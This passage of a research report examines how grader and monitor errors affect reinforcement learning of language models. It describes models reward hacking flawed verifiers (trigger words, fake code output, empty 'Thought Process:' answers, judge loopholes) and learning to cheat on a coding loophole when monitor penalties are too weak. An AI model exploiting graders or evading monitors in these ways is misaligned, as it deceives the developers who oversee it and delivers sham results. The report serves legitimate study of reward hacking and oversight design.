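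The other cause of a lower end point is that real training runs have a limited number of steps. If training with a J = 0.3 grader takes two to three and a half times as many steps and the developer allows no extra ones, the model finishes with lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues' runs illustrate this. They had no KL penalty, yet the accuracy of models trained with positive-J graders still ranged from 20.8% down to 14.6% after 1,410 steps. The researchers take no position on where the curves would have ended with more training.

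El Mansouri and colleagues measured larger losses. They trained several small models with Dr. GRPO after flipping correct verdicts at fixed rates. The table gives final accuracy on GSM8K.

| J | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 15% | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 30% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
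| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 50% | 48.4% | 35.0% |

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between models even when the grader had the same J, so J alone cannot explain it. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a grader with J = 0.3 cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.2% to 24.9%, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 52.8% to 52.6%.

These losses also do not measure the theorem's effect alone. Gupta and Joshi point out that the runs combined a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. Clipping is the usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. In a short additional experiment, clipping raised accuracy under noise by about six points, so unusually unstable updates probably caused part of the damage.

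More computing power does not necessarily let noisy training catch up with clean training. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that noisy training still fell short when the number of rollouts per prompt increased, with sharply diminishing returns. This is weaker evidence against "rate, not fate" than it may seem, because the theory predicts recovery through more training steps, not more rollouts per prompt. Extra rollouts make each update less erratic, but the average reward gap stays at J.

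### Flipping whole questions or single answers

In some experiments, models learned well despite high error rates. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, with four rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that every correct answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. The model scored about 5% on the MATH-500 test before training. Its score peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped for 40% of questions.

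A flip rate of 40% means h = 60% and f = 40%, so J is 0.2. If the model was right about 5% of the time on the training problems too, then about 93% of the answers that earned points at first were wrong. The model improved anyway, because a correct answer was still more likely to earn a point than a wrong one. Training collapsed at a flip rate of 50%, where J is zero.

Lv and colleagues chose to flip whole questions because they expected flipping single answers to do little harm beyond slowing learning. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two under GRPO and found that flipping single answers did more harm. They trained on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each, and validated on 90. The reward was the share of tests passed. The table gives the best validation score, as a percentage, for different patterns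 of flipping 10% of test results.

| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for the whole group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test, for the whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests for one rollout | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One test for one rollout | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Flips across a whole group reduced performance by at most 1.4 points, while flips within a group reduced it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern was the same for both models.

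If a flip reverses every reward in a group, it reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. With a flip rate e, the average advantage is (1 − e)A − eA = (1 − 2e)A, where A is the clean advantage. Here h = 1 − e and f = e, so the factor 1 − 2e equals h − f, which is J. Flipping rollouts individually gives the same average reward, but it also changes the group's mean and standard deviation.

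The difference is probably greatest on problems the model has mastered. If all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, flipping the whole group changes every reward from 1 to 0. The rewards are still equal, so the policy does not change. Flipping single rollouts at a rate of 10% disturbs about 81% of such groups, and a lone flip produces the −3.87 from the earlier example. Models that pass around 90% of tests will produce many such groups. PPO does not rescale rewards within each group, which may be why Lv and colleagues expected single flips to be harmless.

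With whole-group flips at higher rates, Qwen3 8B's score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to a rate of 20%, fell 2.0 points short at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The experiment does not establish that 20% noise is safe, because the 95% confidence interval at that rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts matched the clean run.

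Real false alarms seem to lie between the two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight rollouts for the same problem, where 0 would mean the failures are independent and 1 would mean they always coincide. Some of that correlation may only reflect how hard the problem is. Even a checker that rejects every correct answer to a problem differs from a whole-group flip, because it does not reward the wrong answers.

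### When J is not enough

Random errors harmed Llama-3.1-8B more than Qwen. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, Llama's score on MATH-500 fell to zero. J was 0.4, twice as high as in the run where Qwen2.5-7B reached 72%, and the equation predicts slower learning, not collapse. Model size does not explain the difference, because the smaller Qwen2.5-3B still learned with 40% of rewards flipped, though more slowly.

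Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned before this stage of training. They argue that a wrong answer from a Qwen model often contains sound reasoning, which a mistaken reward still reinforces, while a wrong answer from a weaker reasoner contains less of it.

To test this idea, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". The model reached 70.21% on MATH-500, within two points of the run with 40% flips. Its score later declined because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of room to give an answer.

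Qwen tolerated only some error on open-ended questions, where a reward model supplied the scores. Reward models with 85% and 75% accuracy produced similar policies, and GPT-4o preferred answers from the policy trained with the more accurate one by a net margin of only 4%. A reward model with 65% accuracy produced a clearly worse policy, but lower accuracy may not have been the only reason, because that model's scores also clustered more tightly around the middle of the scale. The reward models were trained networks, so their errors were probably not random.

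### Gains from random rewards

If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and the equation predicts no systematic improvement. Yet in an experiment by Shao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

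Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- Clipping may not be neutral. Shao and colleagues argue that it strengthens habits the model already has, and that one habit of Qwen2.5-Math, reasoning in the style of computer code, happens to help with mathematics.
- The model may have seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
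- The strength of the model may matter more than its family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards on models other than Qwen, and finds the effect of clipping too small to act as a learning signal.

The studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models, and the dispute remains open. But all three explanations imply that a Qwen model's score on an old mathematics benchmark can rise for reasons unrelated to the grader's accuracy. A small drop in score under heavy noise may therefore show only that the model's improvement depended little on the grader. This affects most of the evidence, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

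A run with uninformative rewards helps show how much of a model's improvement depends on the information in its rewards. In Rad and colleagues' run at J = 0, the model gained only 0.6 points, so the gains of 1.8 to 5.8 points with their noisy graders came mostly from the information that remained. Lv and colleagues' run with 50% flips collapsed, which suggests that their 40% run also depended on the little information it had. But their phrase-matching reward, which didn't check answers, did almost as well as the 40% run. That run's score of 72% is therefore weak evidence that a grader with J = 0.2 can teach a model to solve problems it could not already solve.

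Training with a noisy grader can also be compared with training on a reward for correct formatting alone. If the noisy grader produces no better results, the model has learned nothing from the grader's correctness labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained entirely on wrong answer labels did no better than one rewarded only for its format. Those labels came from the model's own mistakes, so the errors were not random, but the comparison is just as useful for random errors.

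Plesner and colleagues' results with GLM4 9B are stronger evidence than another Qwen result would be, because they show tolerance of whole-group flips in a different model family and on code. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, so that tolerance may not extend to every model.

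## What changes when the errors follow a pattern?

When a grader's errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn to avoid acceptable behavior that the grader wrongly flags and to adopt bad behavior that the grader wrongly accepts.

Suppose a group has 16 solutions, all correct, and 12 have formulas in a format that the grader always rejects. Those 12 earn 0 and the other four earn 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each solution in the format gets an advantage of −0.58 and each of the others gets +1.73. Every such update makes the format rarer. If the grader instead rejected 75% of correct answers at random, it would on average reject nine of the 12 and three of the four. Solutions with and without the format would then have the same average advantage, and training would not consistently favour either.

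Once the format has disappeared, all 16 solutions pass, and nothing in the reward brings the format back.

### Sums with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of patterned errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, so that they could track the model's true accuracy while it trained on false rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO's variant of GRPO, using 64 new sums per step and four rollouts per sum. With the perfect verifier, both models rose from roughly 20% accuracy to about 90% in training.

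Each run added one kind of error. Some errors were random. Others consisted of rejecting correct answers in a particular format, accepting wrong answers close to the right number, or accepting any answer that contained a chosen word. The table gives the trained models' percentage accuracy on 500 new sums.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random false alarms on 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
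| Random misses on 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| False alarm if the output contains a certain formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| False alarm if the output lacks that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Miss if the answer is within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Miss if the output contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Miss if the output contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The researchers sorted the training curves into three kinds of failure. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls well below the clean run. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes almost to zero. Random errors and patterned false alarms mostly produced delays, while patterned misses produced plateaus and collapses. They found the same division when they repeated the main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and with two other training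 algorithms.

### False alarms remove the habit and spare the score

The formula marker in the table is the LaTeX code that opens a displayed equation. Models trained with the perfect verifier used it often, so a verifier that rejected every correct answer containing it rejected much of their normal output. Both models first stopped using the marker, then improved as usual and finished within half a point of the clean runs.

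The reverse rule, which rejected correct answers without the marker, reduced Qwen's performance just as little. But it left OLMo almost nine points behind, although Egashira and colleagues describe the general effect of patterned false alarms as a delay. A policy can therefore take more than 500 steps to recover, even when it only has to adopt a piece of notation.

A harsher rule rejected every correct answer written in English. At first the false-alarm rate was close to 100%, so J was close to zero. Random errors with the same J would have left the models with almost nothing to learn from for the whole run. Here the false-alarm rate fell quickly because the models found ways around the rule. Qwen began to answer in Chinese. OLMo filled its responses with repetitive English words, which made the language-identification program misclassify them. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though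 after a longer delay than with the format rule.

These runs recovered by the experiment's measure, because the verifier checked the number in the final box and that number was increasingly correct. But an English-speaking user would find the Chinese answers useless and OLMo's answers full of pointless words, and the accuracy score reflects neither change.

The policy can adapt in this way only if it can avoid the error. Egashira and colleagues argue that if a verifier rejects everything in some domain, training there will at best stall. They did not test this case, but their conclusion follows from the equal rewards described earlier for a flagged medical topic, as long as the monitor flags every reply, including refusals.

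False alarms in ordinary use seem to be harder for a model to avoid than those triggered by a single marker. Xu and colleagues rechecked a rule checker's verdicts from mathematics training and found that false alarms stayed frequent at every step. Their rate would have fallen if the models had learned to satisfy the checker. Over the whole of training, the checker rejected at least one correct answer to 46.7% of the problems for one model and 50.5% for the other. Many of these false alarms depended on how somebody had worded the reference answer to a particular problem. The models couldn't see that wording, so no single change of habit would have avoided all the false alarms.

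The policy can therefore avoid some of a grader's false alarms by adopting a habit, while others continue to lower its reward. Standard tests may show little of either effect, just as most of TinyV's gain appeared only on answers that are hard to check.

### Two trigger words

The two word rules in the table introduced the same kind of error by rewarding any output that contained a particular word. They had very different effects because the models did more than insert the word.

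When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy opened its response with that word and then worked through the sum mostly as before. Soon nearly every rollout contained the trigger and earned full reward, whether or not the answer was right. Because the rewards in each group were equal, the advantages were zero and learning stopped. Qwen's accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model still solved 90.0% of sums at least once in 16 attempts, against 91.0% for the cleanly trained model, so it could often find the right answer but had stopped learning to do so reliably.

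With "python", the policy wrote a short program for the sum and then made up its output, because it could not run code. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one response gave −33.054. Training rewarded these made-up outputs every time, and the policy stopped working sums out by hand. Qwen's final accuracy was 0.6%, or 4.0% with 16 attempts.

Real judge models have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge accepted the opening words of an argument as a correct answer, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:" with nothing after it. The wider danger was known well before this work. In 2023, Gao and colleagues derived scaling laws for the damage done by optimising too hard against a learned reward model.

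The initial error rate is a poor guide to how much harm such misses will do. Egashira and colleagues tested a rule that accepted any answer within a certain distance above or below the right number, then halved the range to cover only answers that were too high or only those that were too low. The one-sided rule made fewer misses at the start but produced worse models, most clearly with OLMo. They attribute this to the rule steadily pushing the policy towards overestimating or underestimating.

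### Predicting the outcome

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between their two trigger words with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It measures whether outputs containing a pattern tend to be better or worse than the other outputs for the same prompt, as judged by a perfect verifier:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain the pattern t

A*(y) is the true advantage of output y, meaning the advantage it would receive under perfect grading. Suppose two rollouts in a group of four are correct, with true advantages of +1 each, and the other two are wrong, with −1 each. If the pattern appears in one correct rollout and both wrong ones, C, the average true advantage of the rollouts with the pattern, is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. If the pattern is unrelated to correctness, C is near zero.

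To test whether C predicts the outcome, the researchers sampled 10,240 outputs from the untrained model and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any output containing the phrase. The table shows four of these runs.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
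|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% | Correct working that uses the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% | Correct working that includes the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% | Repeating the instructions instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% | Correct working without the phrase |

A common phrase with a negative C led to collapse, because the false reward reinforced outputs that were already worse than average. A rare phrase with a negative C did no harm, because the model received most of its rewards for correct answers, which seldom contained the phrase, and the phrase disappeared before it could spread. A phrase with a positive C led to a plateau even when it was rare at first, because it spread along with the correct answers.

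How often a model produces the trigger at the start of training also explains why the same trigger can ruin one model and leave another unaffected. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the false reward for the word had no effect on it.

The effect also depends on how reliably the verifier rewards the trigger. When it rewarded "python" only half the time, the models did not learn to use it and trained almost normally. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse and then partly recovered. This could be because a trick rewarded 80% of the time earns more than trying to solve the problems while the model gets most of them wrong, but less once it can solve 85% of them.

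Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a similar rule with real judge models. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with a judge's verdict as the only reward, using seven judges. They listed in advance 14 tricks that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They defined each trick's exposure as how often the Qwen model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In the 12 main runs where the Qwen model learned to exploit a trick, the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs.

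The policy produced these tricks unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so the researchers taught it the tricks beforehand. The results therefore show which loophole a policy will exploit first only if that policy already tends to produce several of them.

Tricks that the judge often accepted did not spread if it accepted honest attempts nearly as often. The judge accepted one trick 30% of the time, but the trick did not spread because the judge accepted 26% of the policy's outputs overall. For the same reason, all the exploitation happened on hard problems, where Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted trick receives about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy ones.

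False alarms should have the opposite effect. One flagged rollout gets a large negative advantage when most of its group passes, such as −3.87 for a single flag among sixteen, but the flag changes little when most of the group fails anyway. False alarms that follow a pattern will therefore probably remove a habit fastest on prompts that the policy already handles well.

### Occasional access to a perfect verifier

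A developer who cannot afford perfect grading for a whole run may be able to afford it occasionally, for example by paying experts or using a much larger model. Egashira and colleagues simulated this by switching between the flawed verifier and a perfect one. For the errors that had caused plateaus, using the perfect verifier at one step in ten recovered most of the lost performance, though training took longer. For the "python" trigger, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect verifier at every second step.

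In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct answers. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so all its advantages were zero and the policy learned only from the perfect steps. This protects performance on the task but doesn't remove the unwanted habit of using the trigger.

The same remedy would probably do little to restore a harmless habit that false alarms had trained away, such as answering in English. A perfect verifier for arithmetic checks only whether the sum is right, so it rewards correct answers in English and Chinese equally. It could help early on by rewarding English answers before they disappear, but afterwards its rewards would not push the policy back towards English.

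### Patterned errors that offer no general trick

A trigger word works on every problem, so the policy only has to learn it once. But many real errors are specific to one prompt. For instance, a weak test suite may accept a certain wrong program for one task every time the policy writes it.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such errors. Each Python problem in MBPP comes with only about three tests, and a later project added roughly a hundred more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward. On held-out problems, which Zhang scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. The gaps were similarly small for two other model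 families.

The share of rewarded programs that were wrong also stayed about the same throughout training, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that appeared wrong. Even so, Zhang found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the weak tests, since a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem doesn't help with the next.

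Some of these apparent misses were correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward and then failed the extra tests, and could confirm that about 48% were wrong. The reassuring result comes only from models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 400 steps. A stronger model might find a trick that works across many weak test suites.

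Wrong reference answers do more damage. They produce both kinds of error because the checker rejects every correct answer to the problem and accepts one wrong answer, so J for that problem is negative. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. When 10% of the references were wrong, average accuracy on mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower than with clean data. When all were wrong, it was 9.8 points lower. The model trained only on wrong references still beat the untrained model on a first attempt, but it scored up to 6.1 points lower when given several attempts per problem, so training had reduced the number of problems it could solve.

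Gupta and Joshi class these labels among the errors that a policy cannot exploit. That is true in that no single phrase or format earns the reward, but the policy's average reward was still 149% higher than with correct labels, because the wrong answers were ones it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model for its existing mistakes and the model explores less. When they used random whole numbers as the references, the errors no longer matched the model's usual mistakes, and accuracy fell well below that of the untrained model. Every reference was wrong in both cases, so the share of wrong references cannot explain the difference.

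Human labelling errors also follow patterns. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a widely used set of database questions and found mistakes in 62% of the reference answers. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original answers than on the corrected ones.

### Are misses the more dangerous error?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that misses do more harm than false alarms at equal J. For random errors, their only evidence is one comparison by Rad and colleagues at J = 0.3, and the GSM8K experiment found the opposite. In the arithmetic runs with 50% random errors, Qwen did slightly better under false alarms than under misses, but OLMo did much worse under false alarms.

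The evidence is much stronger for patterned errors. A trigger word that earns a false reward lets the policy get full reward without doing the task. With a patterned false alarm, the policy can still earn reward only through correct work, so it has to find a form of correct work that the grader accepts. Even the rule against English only delayed learning, while the "python" rule destroyed it.

This argument depends on the task reward measuring what the developer cares about. In all these experiments, the researchers compared accuracy on the rewarded task, which the reward protects. If the policy dropped a habit that helped it solve sums, it would lose reward, and training would push it to restore the habit. A habit with a conditional advantage near zero has no such protection, because the task reward is nearly the same with or without it. A small but consistent penalty can therefore remove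 it. The language and tone of a model's replies, and whether it discusses a subject, may all be habits of this kind.

Training can easily make models less likely to admit that they cannot answer a question, even when no faulty monitor is involved. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on mathematics problems that all had answers. "I don't know" never earned a reward, which was right for those problems. When the models were then given problems that lacked a vital piece of information, they admitted that they could not answer no more than 2% of the time. For some models and tests, that rate had fallen by more than 80%. Scores on ordinary mathematics tests would not have revealed the change.

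In one commercial case, training made a habit grow instead of shrinking it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied. No evaluation score dropped to signal the problem, and OpenAI first noticed it in November, after releasing GPT-5.1. The company had not found the cause when it began training GPT-5.5, which developed the same habit.

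Neither case measures the harm from a monitor's false alarms, because the grader in Song and colleagues' experiment applied its rule correctly and OpenAI's reward was a bonus, not a penalty. But both show that training can change behaviour that the task score does not track, and in OpenAI's case the goblins also appeared outside the prompts that caused them. The effects of a wrongful penalty might spread in the same way.

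The ranking of the two errors should therefore not carry over to monitors that penalise behaviour no other reward encourages. Misses can still do more damage in a single run, and losing a formula marker hardly matters. But a developer who measures true accuracy will notice if misses cause it to collapse, and will stop the run. If false positives train out a useful habit, the model may still pass every test and reach its users.

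A developer who knows which habit is at risk can protect it by rewarding it. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Three of the four models then gave that answer on 73% to 90% of the unanswerable test problems, but the fourth, which had 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed. Accuracy fell by five points or less on four of the five ordinary tests, and by three to ten points on the fifth, which had only 40 questions.

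## What happens when a monitor's penalty is added to a task reward?

In most of the experiments so far, the grader's verdict was the whole reward. Here the policy also earns reward for the task, so a monitor's penalty deters bad behaviour only if it outweighs the extra task reward that the behaviour earns. If the monitor raises false alarms, the same penalty can also remove acceptable behaviour that earns only a little extra task reward.

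### How large a penalty deters cheating?

Suppose that cheating earns g more points of task reward, on average, than an honest attempt, and that the monitor subtracts L points for each flag. It flags cheating with probability h and an honest attempt with probability f, so the average deductions are hL and fL. Cheating is the worse choice if g − hL is less than −fL, which rearranges to

L(h − f) > g

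The left side is the penalty multiplied by J. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) derives the same inequality for a fine, a criminal's gain and a court's two kinds of error, and credits it to Png (1986). In both settings, raising the false-alarm rate by one point weakens deterrence as much as lowering the hit rate by one point.

In the LeetCode environment, a successful cheat earns 3.5 points. If the model solves 20% of problems honestly, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.1 points on average, so g is 2.4. With a monitor that has h = 90% and f = 5%, J is 0.85, and the penalty must exceed 2.4/0.85, or about 2.8 points, to make cheating less rewarding than an honest attempt. With a 3.0-point penalty, cheating earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns 0.95. With a 2.0-point penalty, cheating earns 1.7 and an honest attempt earns 1.0, so the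 policy learns to cheat even though the monitor catches 90% of cheats.

GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so the relevant solve rate is per problem. If p is that rate, g equals 3(1 − p), and a penalty of 3.0 deters cheating only where J is greater than 1 − p. On a problem the model never solves, J would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. A penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer therefore cannot deter cheating on these problems, where the model has the most to gain from it.

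### When does a penalty remove something acceptable?

Now compare two acceptable ways of doing the task. One of them, behaviour k, earns d more points than a blander alternative, but the monitor flags it at a rate f_k, while it flags the alternative at a lower rate f₀. Training favours the blander alternative if

d < L(f_k − f₀)

Suppose the model solves 30% of problems when it writes a few harmless tests beside its code and 20% when it does not, so that writing tests adds 0.3 points to its expected task reward. If the monitor flags 30% of honest programs with tests and 3% of those without, a penalty of 3.0 lowers the expected reward for writing tests by 0.81 points relative to plain programs. This outweighs the 0.3-point gain, so the model learns to stop writing tests, which raises its total reward but leaves it solving fewer problems.

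A smaller penalty would preserve the habit only if it were below 0.3/0.27, or about 1.1 points. Deterring cheating relative to plain programs requires a penalty of at least 2.4/0.87, or about 2.8 points if h is 90%, so no single penalty does both. In general, a penalty that does both exists only if d/(f_k − f₀) is greater than g/(h − f₀).

This side effect is hard to detect from the monitor's overall false-alarm rate, which is only about 4.4% in this example if 5% of honest programs contain tests. The law has a similar side effect. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) note in *law, public enforcement of* that mistaken convictions weaken deterrence and also discourage people from desirable activities.

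Both inequalities compare average rewards. They show which way training pushes the policy, but not how fast the policy changes or whether a KL penalty stops it partway.

Unlike a penalty, screening subtracts nothing from the reward. Any output the monitor doesn't flag keeps its full reward, so a useful habit that triggers many false alarms still becomes more common, only more slowly. Unless the hit rate is 100%, training also reinforces the cheats that the monitor misses. Screening is therefore gentler on acceptable behaviour than a penalty is, but weaker against bad behaviour.

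### Three runs per setting

Wong and colleagues first compared the two methods in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems with the loophole open, running each setting three times for 200 steps. The penalty was 3.0 points. One monitor used the true labels. They simulated monitors that were 90% and 70% accurate by flipping some of those labels at random. They also tested an activation probe and a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

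With the true labels, both methods worked. The trained models cheated in about 0% of answers under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. They also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers did not expect this and could not explain it.

With less accurate monitors, penalties suppressed cheating better than screening did, but coding skill fell further under penalties. Only one penalty run ended with a cheating rate above 20%, compared with four screening runs. Under both methods, final coding performance fell as the monitor's accuracy fell, with a correlation across all the monitors of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At equal accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3), which suggests a real but possibly very small advantage.

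The penalty run that failed used a monitor with 90% accuracy. At about step 50, the monitor missed a few cheats, which raised the average reward for cheating above the overall average. By about step 100, about 20% of rollouts were cheats. The monitor caught 90% of these, which earned 0.5 points each, and missed the other 10%, which earned 3.5. Cheating therefore earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 earned by an honest program that failed its tests. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but warned that it would also punish wrongly flagged programs more heavily.

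Some screening runs failed because the monitor flagged too many rollouts. In one run, it removed more than half of them, so the few cheats it missed had a large influence in the small batch that remained. Correct answers were rare, so these cheats were also the highest-scoring outputs left.

The judge caught 85% to 95% of the cheats but was right about only half of all rollouts, so most of its mistakes were false alarms. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection against cheating, while with screening, two of the three runs learned to cheat. Both methods badly hurt coding skill.

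### Blame for innocent parts of an output

The researchers attribute the loss of skill to GRPO spreading each penalty over the whole output, so that penalties from an inaccurate monitor discourage harmless parts of the model's solutions.

Suppose, for example, that all 16 programs in a group are correct and the monitor wrongly flags four of them. Each flagged program gets an advantage of −1.73, and each of the others gets +0.58. If three of the flagged programs and three of the other twelve happen to use recursion, the recursive programs average −0.58 and the rest average +0.35. The update then discourages recursion, even though recursion didn't cause the flags.

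Chance coincidences like this cancel out over many groups, but the penalty keeps falling on an innocent feature that regularly appears with whatever triggers the monitor. If a model tends to write tests and detailed comments together, penalties from a monitor that reacts only to the tests could train away both habits.

Even when no innocent feature takes the blame, random false alarms weaken the update by raising the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. For a model that solves 20% of problems and never cheats, this standard deviation is 1.2 without a monitor. With penalties it rises to

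√(1.44 + L² f(1 − f))

The average reward gap between correct and failing programs stays at 3.0 points, because false alarms are equally likely for both. After the division, the gap in advantage is smaller. The table shows the average push towards correct programs in a large group, as a percentage of the push with no monitor. Screening doesn't change the gap but removes a share f of the rollouts.

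| False-alarm rate | Penalty of 3.0 | Penalty of 6.0 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 68% | 95% |
| 10% | 80% | 55% | 90% |
| 30% | 66% | 40% | 70% |
| 50% | 62% | 37% | 50% |

These figures fit the experiment's finding that screening reduces skill slightly less at moderate error rates. They also suggest that screening may reduce skill more when a monitor flags around half of all honest work, although the experiment had too few runs to test that.

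A monitor that scores individual tokens could direct the penalty at the suspicious part. The researchers proposed this but did not try it, and noted that such monitors would be harder to train.

### Random errors did less harm than real ones

With only three runs per setting, chance could have strongly affected the earlier results. In November 2026, Wong and colleagues published a larger study with ten runs per setting and coding runs twice as long, at 400 steps. The study added two environments, medical advice and the biographies described earlier, but most of its experiments again used the LeetCode loophole.

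With real monitors, the model still learned to cheat in most runs, whether the penalty came from a probe or a judge model (Qwen3 235B). The models trained with the judge ended slightly better at coding than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe ended slightly worse.

Simulated monitors that made random errors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, suppressed cheating and preserved coding skill at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher measured accuracy. On a test set collected before training, the judge was 86% accurate and the probe 76%. The researchers attribute the difference to the pattern in the real monitors' errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

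The paper compares expected rewards under a monitor with 90% accuracy. A cheat earns 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 points. When cheating breaks out, the model typically solves about 35% of problems, so an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 points before any penalty. A 10% chance of losing 3.0 points reduces this to 1.25, which is still more than cheating earns on average. The paper describes false alarms as penalizing correct attempts, but its figure of 1.25 requires them to penalize failed honest attempts too. If only correct attempts risked a penalty, an honest attempt would earn about 1.45 points.

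This result is compatible with the failed run in December, where cheating also earned 0.8, because the comparison there was with a program that fails rather than an average attempt. At 90% accuracy, honest work earns more reward than cheating on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time, and less on the rest.

The next table uses the inequality to give, for each monitor in the larger study, the solve rate above which cheating has a lower expected reward than an honest attempt. The hit rates and false-alarm rates are from before training.

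| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | J | Solve rate needed, penalty of 3.0 | Solve rate needed, penalty of 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 20% | any |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 | 36% | any |
| Probe trained on general deception | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 59% | 17% |
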